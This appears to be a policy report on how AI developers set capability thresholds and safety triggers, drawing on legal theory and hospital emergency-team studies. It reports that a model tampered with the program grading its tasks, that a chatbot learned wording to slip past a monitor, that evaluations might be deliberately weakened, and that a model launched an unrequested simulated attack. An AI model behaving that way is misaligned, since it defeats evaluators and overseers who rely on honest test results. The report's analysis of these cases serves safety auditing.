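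In November 2026, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of the policy. Before counting this as a trigger that worked, an auditor would want to know which part Anthropic activated, on what evidence, and what it did next. Later that month, Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its safeguards. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that chief executive Dario Amodei said no safety incident had prompted the delay. The delay may well make the model safer, but it is evidence that a trigger works only if a threshold required it.

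### How twelve frameworks scored

The three developers are fairly typical. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They published a score, quotations and their reasoning for each of the 780 pairs of company and criterion.

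Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best score on every criterion would have reached 54%, so some frameworks already contained much of what others lacked.

The companies scored especially low on quantified limits. All twelve scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would tolerate, often because they used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. The median was 17% for risk analysis and evaluation as a whole, which includes setting thresholds. The researchers looked for thresholds in pairs, so that if a measure of danger reaches one level, a measure of the safeguards must reach another. The boiler rule has only the first of these two thresholds.

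The scores are partly subjective, as the researchers acknowledge. They reflect whether a commitment is present, not how good it is, so a framework with a precise but badly chosen number could score well. The scores also go out of date. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced a rewrite of its policy, replacing the version in force when the study came out. The new promise of regular Risk Reports would probably raise Anthropic's score, and the weaker promise to delay would probably lower it.

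Vague thresholds may also benefit developers legally. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a company violates its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. If a developer adds a number and a test to a threshold, its violations become easier to prove.

### Translating thresholds into expected harm

OpenAI's cyber thresholds describe what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's describes the harm that would result. A model could therefore reach OpenAI's High level without reaching Google DeepMind's threshold. Anterola and colleagues tried to put both on one scale, using the formula

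expected harm = attempts × probability of success × harm per success.

They apply it to ten kinds of cyberattack. For ransomware against large companies, they assume 50,000 attempts a year without AI, of which half succeed at a cost of $4 million each, or $100 billion in total. They then assume that a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview adds 10% more attempts, and that 60% of the extra ones succeed:

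5,000 × 0.60 × $4 million = $12 billion.

Adding up all ten gives $67.9 billion of extra harm a year if anyone can use the model through a public service. The estimate changes with the form of release:

| Who can use the model | Extra harm per year |
|---|---|
| Anyone, with the model free to download | $135.8 billion |
| Anyone, through a public service | $67.9 billion |
| Anyone, through a service with safety filters | $39.3 billion |
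| Only customers who pass identity and security checks | $0.32 billion |
| Only the developer's staff | under $0.01 billion |

Most of these parameters are the researchers' own assumptions, as they say repeatedly. They started from a published estimate that cybercrime costs $500 billion a year, with a range of $100 billion to $1 trillion, and chose figures for the ten kinds of attack that would add up to $500 billion. The 60% comes from a simulated network, where Mythos Preview completed an attack in 6 of 10 attempts. Multiplying the chances of success at each stage of an attack gives 8.4% instead, which would reduce the $12 billion to about $1.7 billion.

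The researchers use $1 billion a year as a rough benchmark for unacceptable harm, borrowing the figure from SB 53, although the law applies it to a single incident. On their assumptions, even a model that never completed the simulated attack would add $49.9 billion in harm, mostly by helping with phishing and other simple crimes. The dollar model therefore can't justify setting a cyber threshold at the point where models start completing the attack. The researchers accept this and justify their proposed minimum threshold separately.

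That threshold has both a number and a test. Stronger safeguards would be required once a model completes all 32 steps of the simulated attack at a rate distinguishable from zero, with a fixed computing budget, fixed software and a number of attempts chosen beforehand. To avoid relying on one lucky run, the researchers require the lower end of a confidence interval to exceed zero. But the Clopper–Pearson interval they chose meets this requirement after a single success, however many attempts there are, so the requirement does not protect against a lucky run.

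A few failed attempts are not enough to show that a model's success rate is very low. Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all ten attempts, and the paper lists its success rate as below 5%. By the rule of three, ten failures support an upper limit of only about 30%, and a model that succeeds 5% of the time would fail all ten attempts in 60% of such tests. Supporting the 5% limit would take about 60 attempts with no successes. An auditor should also set a fixed computing budget, because success rates were still rising at the highest budget that the testers tried.

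The test would still have been useful in April 2026, because the common threshold would have required both OpenAI and Anthropic to respond. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the attack twice in ten attempts, and OpenAI classified the model as High and restricted some uses. Mythos Preview did better, but Anthropic's policy contained no cyber threshold, so no trigger applied. According to thezvi, Amodei has since cited the delay of Mythos as an example of Anthropic's caution.

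A third party can rerun the simulated attack, but checking the claim that restricted access is safe takes much more evidence. To get below the $1 billion benchmark, the safeguards would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of that from public access:

$1 billion ÷ $67.9 billion ≈ 0.015.

An auditor would need to know how often impostors pass the identity checks, how often users evade monitoring or jailbreak the model, how often thieves take over accounts, and how well the developer protects the model itself. No existing body can compel all the companies to hand over this evidence to audit a shared threshold.

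Anterola and colleagues couldn't justify any numerical threshold for biology. They treat an attack as a chain of stages and multiply the probabilities. If one stage already succeeds 90% of the time, a model that makes it certain raises the chance of completing the chain by only 11%, so a very high score on a test of knowledge may mean little. It is the later stages that matter, and no widely accepted test covers all of them. Sophisticated biological attacks are also so rare that the researchers had nothing to check an estimate against. They only describe what a future threshold would require.

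For AI research they propose that a developer has crossed the threshold when its models improve at five times the normal rate for at least three months. They chose this because three months at OpenAI's fivefold rate and a year at Anthropic's doubled rate produce the same extra progress:

(5 − 1) × 3 months = (2 − 1) × 12 months = 12 months.

The researchers measure progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Mythos Preview scored 161 on Anthropic's version of the index, about 134 days after Claude Opus 4.5 scored 145. This rate of 43.6 points a year is 2.66 times the normal rate of 16.4, which the researchers took from two older Claude models, so Mythos Preview did not cross the threshold.

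But 2.66 is more than 2, so if Anthropic kept up this pace for a year, it would exceed the doubling in its own policy without ever reaching the common threshold. The two thresholds are equivalent only for the exact durations in the calculation. The result also depends on the release date. A score of 176 would have met the fivefold condition, but releasing the same model ten days later would have brought the ratio down to about 4.8. The researchers recognise that a developer could delay a release to avoid meeting the condition, and suggest that outside auditors observe models before release.

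### One model, three time horizons

Another way to measure progress is METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes in 50% of attempts. In June 2026, METR's result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the model's cheating.

For example, suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take a person 40 hours. It completes three honestly, fails two, and cheats on five, for instance by tampering with the program that marks the work. If cheating counts as failure, its success rate is 30%. If the testers discard the attempts that involved cheating, it is 3 out of 5, or 60%. If cheating counts as success, it is 80%. The model's time horizon is below 40 hours under the first rule and above 40 hours under the other two.

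A policy that required stronger safeguards at 40 hours would have the same problem with GPT-5.6 Sol, since 11.3 hours is below the threshold and the other two figures are above it. The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, or about four and a half doublings. If time horizons double every four months, the choice of scoring method changes the result by as much as a year and a half of progress would.

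How to score cheating depends on what the threshold is meant to measure. If the threshold concerns how much useful research AI can do, cheating should count as failure, because the work is worthless. If it concerns what a model might do when nobody is watching, an attempt in which the model got around the marking program is hardly reassuring. The policy should specify the scoring rule before the test. Otherwise, whoever does the scoring will decide whether the trigger applies. METR also considers its tasks unreliable for measuring anything above 16 hours, which includes the two higher figures.

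### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for cyber capability. On 1 September, it announced that Astra had reached that level, the first OpenAI model to do so.

Under the April 2025 wording, a model reaches the Critical level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out novel kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. An auditor would first have to confirm that this text was still in force in September, then find out which criterion OpenAI relied on and what it counted as "many" or "novel". If a model broke into six well-defended systems out of fifty, two engineers could reasonably disagree about whether it had reached the Critical level.

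The August and September statements also need different evidence. OpenAI could say that it couldn't rule the level out if its tests were too weak to show that Astra was safely below it, but it needed a positive finding to say that Astra had reached it. Between the two dates, OpenAI must have obtained new results, reinterpreted the old ones, or changed its view of the wording, and the two phrases don't show which.

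Later outside evidence is relevant but can't settle this. On 28 September, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that in 29.2% of simulated runs, an early version of Astra carried out an attack that nobody had requested, according to The Next Web. The attack went through the target's software suppliers, and the testers had switched off OpenAI's cyber filters. This fits the second route to Critical better than the first, because the model chose the attack itself. But the institute published the result four weeks after OpenAI's announcement, and a simulated target may not be well defended.

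The response is easier to trace. According to Reuters, by the time OpenAI made its August statement, it had already paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter controls. It later gave only a small group of testers access to the full cyber capabilities. Part of the response therefore began 25 days before OpenAI declared that Astra had reached the Critical level. This resembles the vaccine fridge rule, which treats a missing reading like a warm one. OpenAI had earlier treated GPT-5 as High for biology without definitive evidence, and Anthropic had taken a similar precaution with Claude Opus 4.

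Acting before the evidence is complete is good practice when the potential harm is severe. But if "cannot rule out" is the condition that triggers safeguards in practice, the policy should define it. Otherwise, one developer might require 300 clean trials to rule out a capability while another might accept ten.

### The reply that numbers go out of date

Anthropic dropped prespecified tests in 2024, arguing that they could miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. A related objection is that publishing a number encourages developers to train their models to the test.

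The benchmarks that developers relied on have quickly become outdated. Models now score about 93% on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, so it no longer distinguishes between the best of them. Scores on written questions about biological threats have also reached their ceiling. On the simulated network attack, GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 of the 32 steps, while two models released in April 2026 averaged 22 with a larger computing budget.

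However, a high score doesn't necessarily make a test unsuitable as a trigger. If a policy had required safeguards at 50% on Cybench, the test would have shown which models needed them. It would be useless only for the next threshold up. The biology questions support the developers' case better. Models reached the ceiling on them, but trials of practical help showed much smaller gains, so a threshold based on those questions might have produced a false alarm.

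On a test of dangerous abilities, a developer usually has more reason to aim for a low score than a high one, because a high score would bring the model to the developer's own threshold sooner. The developer could lower the score through training, as with the chatbot that learned milder wording to avoid a monitor, or by testing half-heartedly. Anthropic reported in 2024 that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, though it thought the risk of seriously underestimating its models was low. Keeping the exact questions with an outside tester would help against deliberate training, but not if the developer hands over a weakened version of the model.

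A developer that publishes a threshold score also needs to publish the test set-up. GPT-5.5 scored 81.8% on part of the CyberGym test using OpenAI's own software, while the best published result on the full test was about 20%. Different models produced the two scores, so the set-up may explain only some of the gap. An auditor who knew only that the threshold was "50% on CyberGym" couldn't tell which score to use.

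Developers can write commitments that specify a comparison and a date. In February 2026, Anthropic set itself the goal of finding ways around its weapons filters at least as well as all the outside participants in its bug bounty programme, by 1 January 2027. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met the goal on 6 October, after comparing its automated system with bounties that ran from April to September. Although this is a goal rather than a trigger, and Anthropic assessed the result itself, it set the comparison months before it knew the result.

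The same approach would work for a capability threshold whose test is likely to go out of date. The developer could name the test, the set-up and the number, and set a date for reviewing them. Before replacing a test, the developer could run the old and new tests on the same models and publish the results, checking one against the other as with Bridgman's two ways of measuring length. If a model crossed the threshold on the old test but not on the new one, the developer would have to explain the difference before switching.

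## When a trigger should be left to judgement

An author who defines a trigger completely has to decide what should happen in cases nobody has seen yet. AI developers cite a version of this problem as a reason for keeping their capability thresholds flexible. Legal philosophers have argued about it since the 1950s, using a simpler example.

### No vehicles in the park

In 1958, H.L.A. Hart imagined a rule against taking a vehicle into a public park. In a passage that Harvard's *Legal theory* reproduces, he wrote that the rule plainly covers a car, but asked whether it also covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars and aeroplanes. He concluded that a general word has a core of settled meaning and a "penumbra of debatable cases". He called this feature of rules open texture in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of his 1961 book *The Concept of Law*.

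A definition of "vehicle" would still get some cases wrong. If the council bans "any wheeled machine with a motor", it keeps out cars and allows bicycles, but it also keeps out electric wheelchairs and allows a horse and cart. The council can add a clause for each, but cases it didn't foresee, such as a hovercraft, will still come up.

Hart thought the problem was more than wording. When the council wrote the rule, it was thinking of cars, and it chose a quiet park over the convenience of driving through. It never weighed that quiet against a child's fun in an electric toy car, so somebody has to do that when the child turns up. A longer definition might give an answer, but nobody would have considered whether it was a good one.

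According to Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, Lon Fuller went further and insisted that the wording of a rule can never settle a case by itself. His counterexample was a working army truck that local people want to put on a pedestal as a war memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, yet few people would expect the rule against vehicles in the park to keep out a memorial.

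Neither argument supports leaving a whole trigger undefined. Hart's chapter begins by arguing that law could not exist unless large numbers of people could apply general standards without further direction. A park keeper, for example, can turn cars away without consulting anyone. Open texture is a reason to define the clear cases and name someone to decide the rest, but "symbolic ambiguity" has no clear cases to define.

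### When a rule is cheaper than a judgement

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes rules from standards by when the content of the law is decided. With a rule, such as a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, legislators decide what the law requires before anyone drives. With a standard, such as "drive at a reasonable speed", a court decides afterwards. Standards usually take less work to write than rules but more to apply, because each driver has to guess what a court would decide and each court has to work out what was reasonable.

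The number of cases therefore matters a great deal. Suppose a developer would need 200 hours to write and test a precise trigger, and then 0.1 hours to decide each case. A trigger that relies on judgement would take 5 hours to write and 0.6 hours per case. The precise trigger is cheaper overall if

200 + 0.1n < 5 + 0.6n, or n > 390,

where n is the number of cases. At 40 cases a day, the precise trigger pays for itself within ten days. At 40 a year it takes almost ten years, by which time the developer will have replaced the system. (The hours are invented.)

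The calculation leaves out mistakes. A tested rule will get most cases right if they resemble one another, but if every case is different, the 200 hours may produce a rule that fits none of them well. Kaplow also points out that people are more likely to obey the law if they can easily find out what it requires before they act, which favours rules.

Kaplow (2012) explains in *General Characteristics of Rules* that how detailed the criteria are is a separate question from whether they are set in advance or case by case. A rule can be as crude as a minimum age or as detailed as a tax code, and so can a standard. A keyword filter differs from a thoughtful reader both because it follows a rule and because it considers one factor instead of twenty. A longer rule that included more of those factors might do nearly as well as the reader.

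Someone has to decide before the harm happens whether a safety trigger is met, whereas a court applying traffic law can decide months later whether a speed was reasonable. The gate that monitors a supervisor's heartbeat has 2 seconds to act, which is too little time to ask anyone. Judgement makes sense for cases that are rare, unlike one another, and slow enough for a person to consider.

### Why American courts strike down vague laws

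In the United States, a criminal law can be void for being too vague. The Congressional Research Service's *The Void-for-Vagueness Doctrine in Criminal Law* (2025) gives two reasons. A vague law does not give ordinary people fair notice of what it prohibits. It also allows arbitrary enforcement, because without minimal guidelines police, prosecutors and juries can follow their own preferences. The Supreme Court considers the second reason more important.

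Courts have struck down a law that banned people on pavements from behaving in a manner "annoying to persons passing by", and another that required people to show the police "credible and reliable" identification. In 2015, the Supreme Court struck down a clause that lengthened some sentences if the defendant had an earlier conviction for conduct that "presents a serious potential risk" of injury to others. That wording would look normal in an AI developer's safety policy. The clause clearly covered some conduct, but the majority held that this was not enough to save it.

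Both reasons also apply to safety protocols, even though these carry no prison sentences. An engineer told to make a system halt on symbolic ambiguity can't tell what to build. After an accident, the developer can decide whether the trigger was met based on which answer is more convenient. Vagueness also leads cautious people to avoid more than they need to. The First Amendment Encyclopedia quotes the Court's worry that speakers will "steer far wider of the unlawful zone" if they can't see its edge, and a chatbot developer who can't see where a trigger begins might block many harmless conversations. Vague wording also doesn't reliably win support, judging by the public consultations in Taiwan and Austria.

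The doctrine still leaves plenty of room for judgement. Courts presume that a law is valid, do not strike it down merely because marginal cases are hard, and tolerate more vagueness in civil laws, where the penalties are lighter. Its results are also hard to predict, and Johnson (2023) complains that the two-part test "hardly explains the outcomes" of the Court's cases. The most useful lesson for a safety author is a small drafting point, that the identification law might have survived if it had listed the acceptable documents.

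### Two thermometers and a kiln

If two procedures define two concepts, as Bridgman held, then a thermometer in the ear and one under the tongue measure two different things, and a hospital ward's rule to call the doctor at 38.0 °C is really two rules. Nothing the nurses had learned about fever from one thermometer would apply to the other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Carl Hempel objected that science would end up with endlessly many concepts of temperature and lose the simple laws that connect them.

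A construct can also extend beyond the range of any available test. In the 18th century, the potter Josiah Wedgwood wanted to measure the heat of his kilns, which vaporised mercury and melted glass. He noticed that clay shrinks at very high temperatures, so he made a scale that assumed the shrinkage was proportional to the temperature. Converted to Fahrenheit, his scale put one furnace at 21,877 °F, which was far too high.

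The chemist John Frederic Daniell found it hard to believe Wedgwood's figures, which put the melting point of silver at four and a half times red heat. Anyone who had worked with silver crucibles knew that they melt soon after they glow bright red. Daniell didn't need a better thermometer to make this objection, though strict operationalism would have ruled it out.

A more modest view of definitions avoids both problems. The philosopher Uljana Feest argues that psychologists who offered operational definitions were specifying their terms only partially and temporarily, by stating which signs they took to indicate what they were studying. On this view, evidence can show that a definition is a poor stand-in for what it is meant to indicate.

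A safety rule can work the same way if it states the construct, the procedure that stands in for it, and who may change the procedure. The clinic's fridge rule would name loss of potency as its construct and "above 8.0 °C for 30 minutes" as the current procedure. If a batch lost its potency after a month at 7.9 °C, the clinic should change the procedure, but the nurse who left the vaccines in the fridge would still have followed the rule. Changes should apply only from the date the clinic makes them, so that it can't rewrite the rule after each incident to suit itself.

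By the 1950s, some psychologists were using several procedures to measure the same construct. Hospitals do something similar when they use a nurse's judgement alongside a list of measurements.

### Nurses who are "worried"

Many hospitals have a medical emergency team, also called a rapid-response team, that hurries to an ordinary ward when a patient there is getting worse. Staff call it when a measurement crosses a threshold, such as a pulse above 140 beats a minute. Many of these hospitals also let staff call it simply because they are "worried".

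*When Nurses Worry* (Byrne, Massey and colleagues, 2025) notes that the meaning of "worry" is not always clear. *Nurses' worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients* (Douw, Schoonhoven and colleagues, 2015) reviewed 18 studies and found 37 signs underlying nurses' worry, in ten groups. Some signs, such as a rising need for oxygen, are almost measurements. Others include clammy skin, restlessness and a strange look in the eyes. The last group is knowing that something is wrong without being able to explain why. Nurses sometimes worried before any vital sign had changed.

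Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues (2019), in *The fifth vital sign?*, tested how well worry predicts trouble. Nurses in four units of one hospital scored their worry about each patient from 0 to 4 at the start of a shift and updated the score if it changed. A score of 2 or more meant that the nurse thought the patient was deteriorating. Over 31,159 patient-shifts, the results were:

| Nurse's score | Chance of a transfer to intensive care, per patient-day |
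|---|---|
| Any (the baseline) | 0.15% |
| 3 or 4 | 2.6% |
| 4 | 5.8% |

Three reviewers who didn't know the scores examined the 492 cases in which a nurse had given a 3 or 4, or had given a 2 and asked for someone to come to the bedside. In 380 cases (77%), at least two reviewers agreed that the patient had been deteriorating. Nurses with less than a year's experience were right less often than the others (68% against 79%).

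This is good evidence that nurses' worry is informative, though probably less informative than the figures suggest. After a score of 4, nurses contacted a doctor or another provider 98% of the time, so their worry may have helped cause the transfers it predicted. The reviewers saw only cases where a nurse had been worried, so they couldn't find patients whose decline nobody had noticed.

The figures on agreement are even weaker. A senior nurse independently scored 611 of the patient-shifts, and the two nurses agreed 93% of the time on whether the patient was deteriorating. But nurses gave a score of 2 or more at the start of only about 2.3% of all shifts. Two nurses giving such scores at random at that rate would agree about 96% of the time. The patients whom both nurses scored may have been sicker than average, which would make 93% more impressive, but the researchers reported only raw agreement.

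Worry can also show where a list of measurements has a gap. *Analysis of medical emergency team calls comparing subjective to "objective" call criteria* (2009) covers 3,194 calls at six hospitals. Worry was the most common single reason for a call (29%), and its most common cause was low blood oxygen, which a clip on the finger can measure. Worry alone accounted for a much smaller share of calls in two studies of hospitals whose lists included low oxygen: 23 of 400 calls in *Medical Emergency Team syndromes and an approach to their management*, and about 4% of patients' first calls in *Designing a more efficient, effective and safe Medical Emergency Team (MET) service*. The hospitals differed in other ways, so the oxygen trigger may not explain the whole difference.

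In the six hospitals, 1.1% of calls made because a nurse was worried ended in cardiac arrest, compared with 7.6% of calls based on measurements. The rate may have been lower because nurses called early enough to prevent an arrest, or because they called about patients who were in little danger. Douw and colleagues concluded that it was unclear whether adding worry to the list improves patient outcomes.

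### Defined triggers that people did not act on

The largest early test of these teams was MERIT, a randomised trial in 23 Australian hospitals, published as *Introduction of the medical emergency team (MET) system* (MERIT study investigators, 2005). The investigators assigned 12 hospitals to introduce a team and 11 to carry on as before. Staff in the first group had four months of lectures, videos and booklets, and the calling criteria were on posters and on every identity badge. The investigators then counted cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned admissions to intensive care for six months.

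| | Hospitals with a team | Control hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency calls per 1,000 admissions | 8.7 | 3.1 |
| Arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned intensive care, per 1,000 admissions | 5.31 | 5.86 |

Calls nearly tripled, but the difference in outcomes could easily be due to chance (p = 0.64). Among patients who met the calling criteria and later went to intensive care, staff had called the team for only 30%. This figure excludes patients who met the criteria and recovered on the ward, so it isn't the call rate for everyone who met them.

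The criteria were about as clear as a hospital could make them, and staff still didn't call for most of these patients. The trial therefore says little about whether a team that staff call promptly would save lives. In this report's terms, MERIT set out to validate the rule, but the hospitals would have failed verification. Suppose a prompt call prevents half of all bad outcomes. If staff call for 30% of the patients, the overall reduction is

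0.5 × 0.3 = 15%,

while the investigators had planned the trial to detect a reduction of 30%. Chrysochoou and Gunn (2006), in *Demonstrating the benefit of medical emergency teams proves more difficult than anticipated*, give another reason for the result. Bad outcomes were rarer, and hospitals more varied, than the investigators had expected, so a conclusive trial would have needed more than 100 hospitals.

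Staff seem to use a vague trigger when a hospital permits it. Chen, Bellomo and colleagues (2010), in *Triggers for emergency team activation*, found that staff worry prompted 14.1% of calls in the MERIT hospitals with a team and 0.4% in the control hospitals. Staff gave no specific reason for about another 25% of calls.

However, nobody can calculate how often a MERIT nurse was worried and did not call. Researchers could calculate the 30% because a pulse of 150 leaves a record whether or not anyone responds to it, but worry normally leaves a record only if it leads to a call. Romero-Brufau and colleagues solved this by having nurses write the score down every shift. In their records, somebody came to the bedside only 43% of the time after a score of 4, although the nurse had nearly always made contact.

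### Making a judgement auditable

A written score lets an inspector check what would otherwise be a private feeling. A safety rule should also specify who makes the judgement, by job or on a rota. If the log records the judges' names, an auditor can compare them, as the hospital study compared new nurses with experienced ones.

The judge needs a question and some example cases with their answers. The examples serve the same purpose as the list of documents that the identification law lacked. They should include cases that only just meet the trigger and cases that only just miss it, because a judge can usually decide the easy cases without help.

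The judge should decide by a deadline and write down a reason before anyone knows how the case turned out. The reason may not be the true one, but it shows whether the judge was answering the right question, and recording it early keeps the judge from substituting a better one later.

The rule also needs a default for when the judge is unsure or doesn't reply. The author should choose the default that would do less harm if it were wrong. In most hospitals that would mean sending the team, since an unnecessary visit does less harm than a missed emergency.

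Finally, someone who doesn't know the judge's answers should compare the cases with what happened afterwards. The cases should include a sample in which the judge saw no problem.

### Rewriting "pause on symbolic ambiguity"

Suppose a town uses an AI system to write flood notices for residents' phones, with symbols as well as words. One notice shows a green tick beside the name of a bridge. The tick could mean that the bridge is safe, or that somebody has confirmed the flooding there. The harm is that a resident drives onto a flooded bridge. The original phrase, with "pause" in place of "halt", could become:

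"Before the system posts a flood notice that contains a symbol, it shall pause and show the notice to the duty officer on the rota. Within 5 minutes of the pause, the officer shall answer this question: could a resident take a symbol in this notice to mean that a dangerous place is safe? The officer shall answer 'yes', 'no' or 'unsure' and give a one-sentence reason. If the answer is 'no', the system shall post the notice unchanged. If the answer is 'yes' or 'unsure', or if no answer arrives in time, the system shall post the words without the symbols. The system shall store the notice, the answer, the reason and the time of each step."

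The officer would also have some examples:

| Notice | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Green tick beside "Mill Bridge" | Yes | A resident could think the bridge is open |
| Thumbs-up beside "Thanks for your reports of water on Mill Lane" | Yes | A resident could think the lane is fine |
| No-entry sign beside "Mill Bridge closed" | No | The sign and the words agree |
| Picture of a wave beside "Mill Lane flooded" | No | It might suggest the seaside, but not that the lane is safe |

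A program can find the symbols, so the pause needs no judgement. The officer makes only the decisions a program would make badly. The default is to post the words without the symbols, because delaying a flood warning until somebody replies could be worse than any confusing symbol.

An inspector can now check several claims that the original phrase left open:

| Claim | How to check it |
|---|---|
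| The system paused whenever it should have | Search all posted notices for symbols and compare them with the log |
| Officers answered in time | Read the stored times |
| The system removed symbols when it had to | Compare the answers with the posted notices |
| Officers apply the question alike | Have two officers judge the same notices separately and calculate kappa |
| Officers' answers are right | Ask residents what the original notices mean |

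The last check takes the most work. The town could show each original notice to 20 residents who haven't seen the officer's answer, and count it as dangerous if at least two of them think a flooded place is safe. Suppose the system produced 300 notices with symbols in a year, and the officers had the symbols removed from 60. Residents misread 42 of those 60, so 18 removals were unnecessary. They also misread 3 of a random sample of 60 from the 240 that the officers passed. This suggests about 12 misses in the year, and a catch rate of

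42 ÷ (42 + 12) ≈ 78%.

With such a small sample, the number of misses could be from about 3 to 33, so the true catch rate could be as low as 56%. The town could narrow the range by testing more of the notices the officers passed.

The records may also show that some of the judgement is unnecessary. If 25 of the 42 dangerous notices contained a green tick, the town could ban green ticks in flood notices, and a program could enforce the ban without asking the officer.
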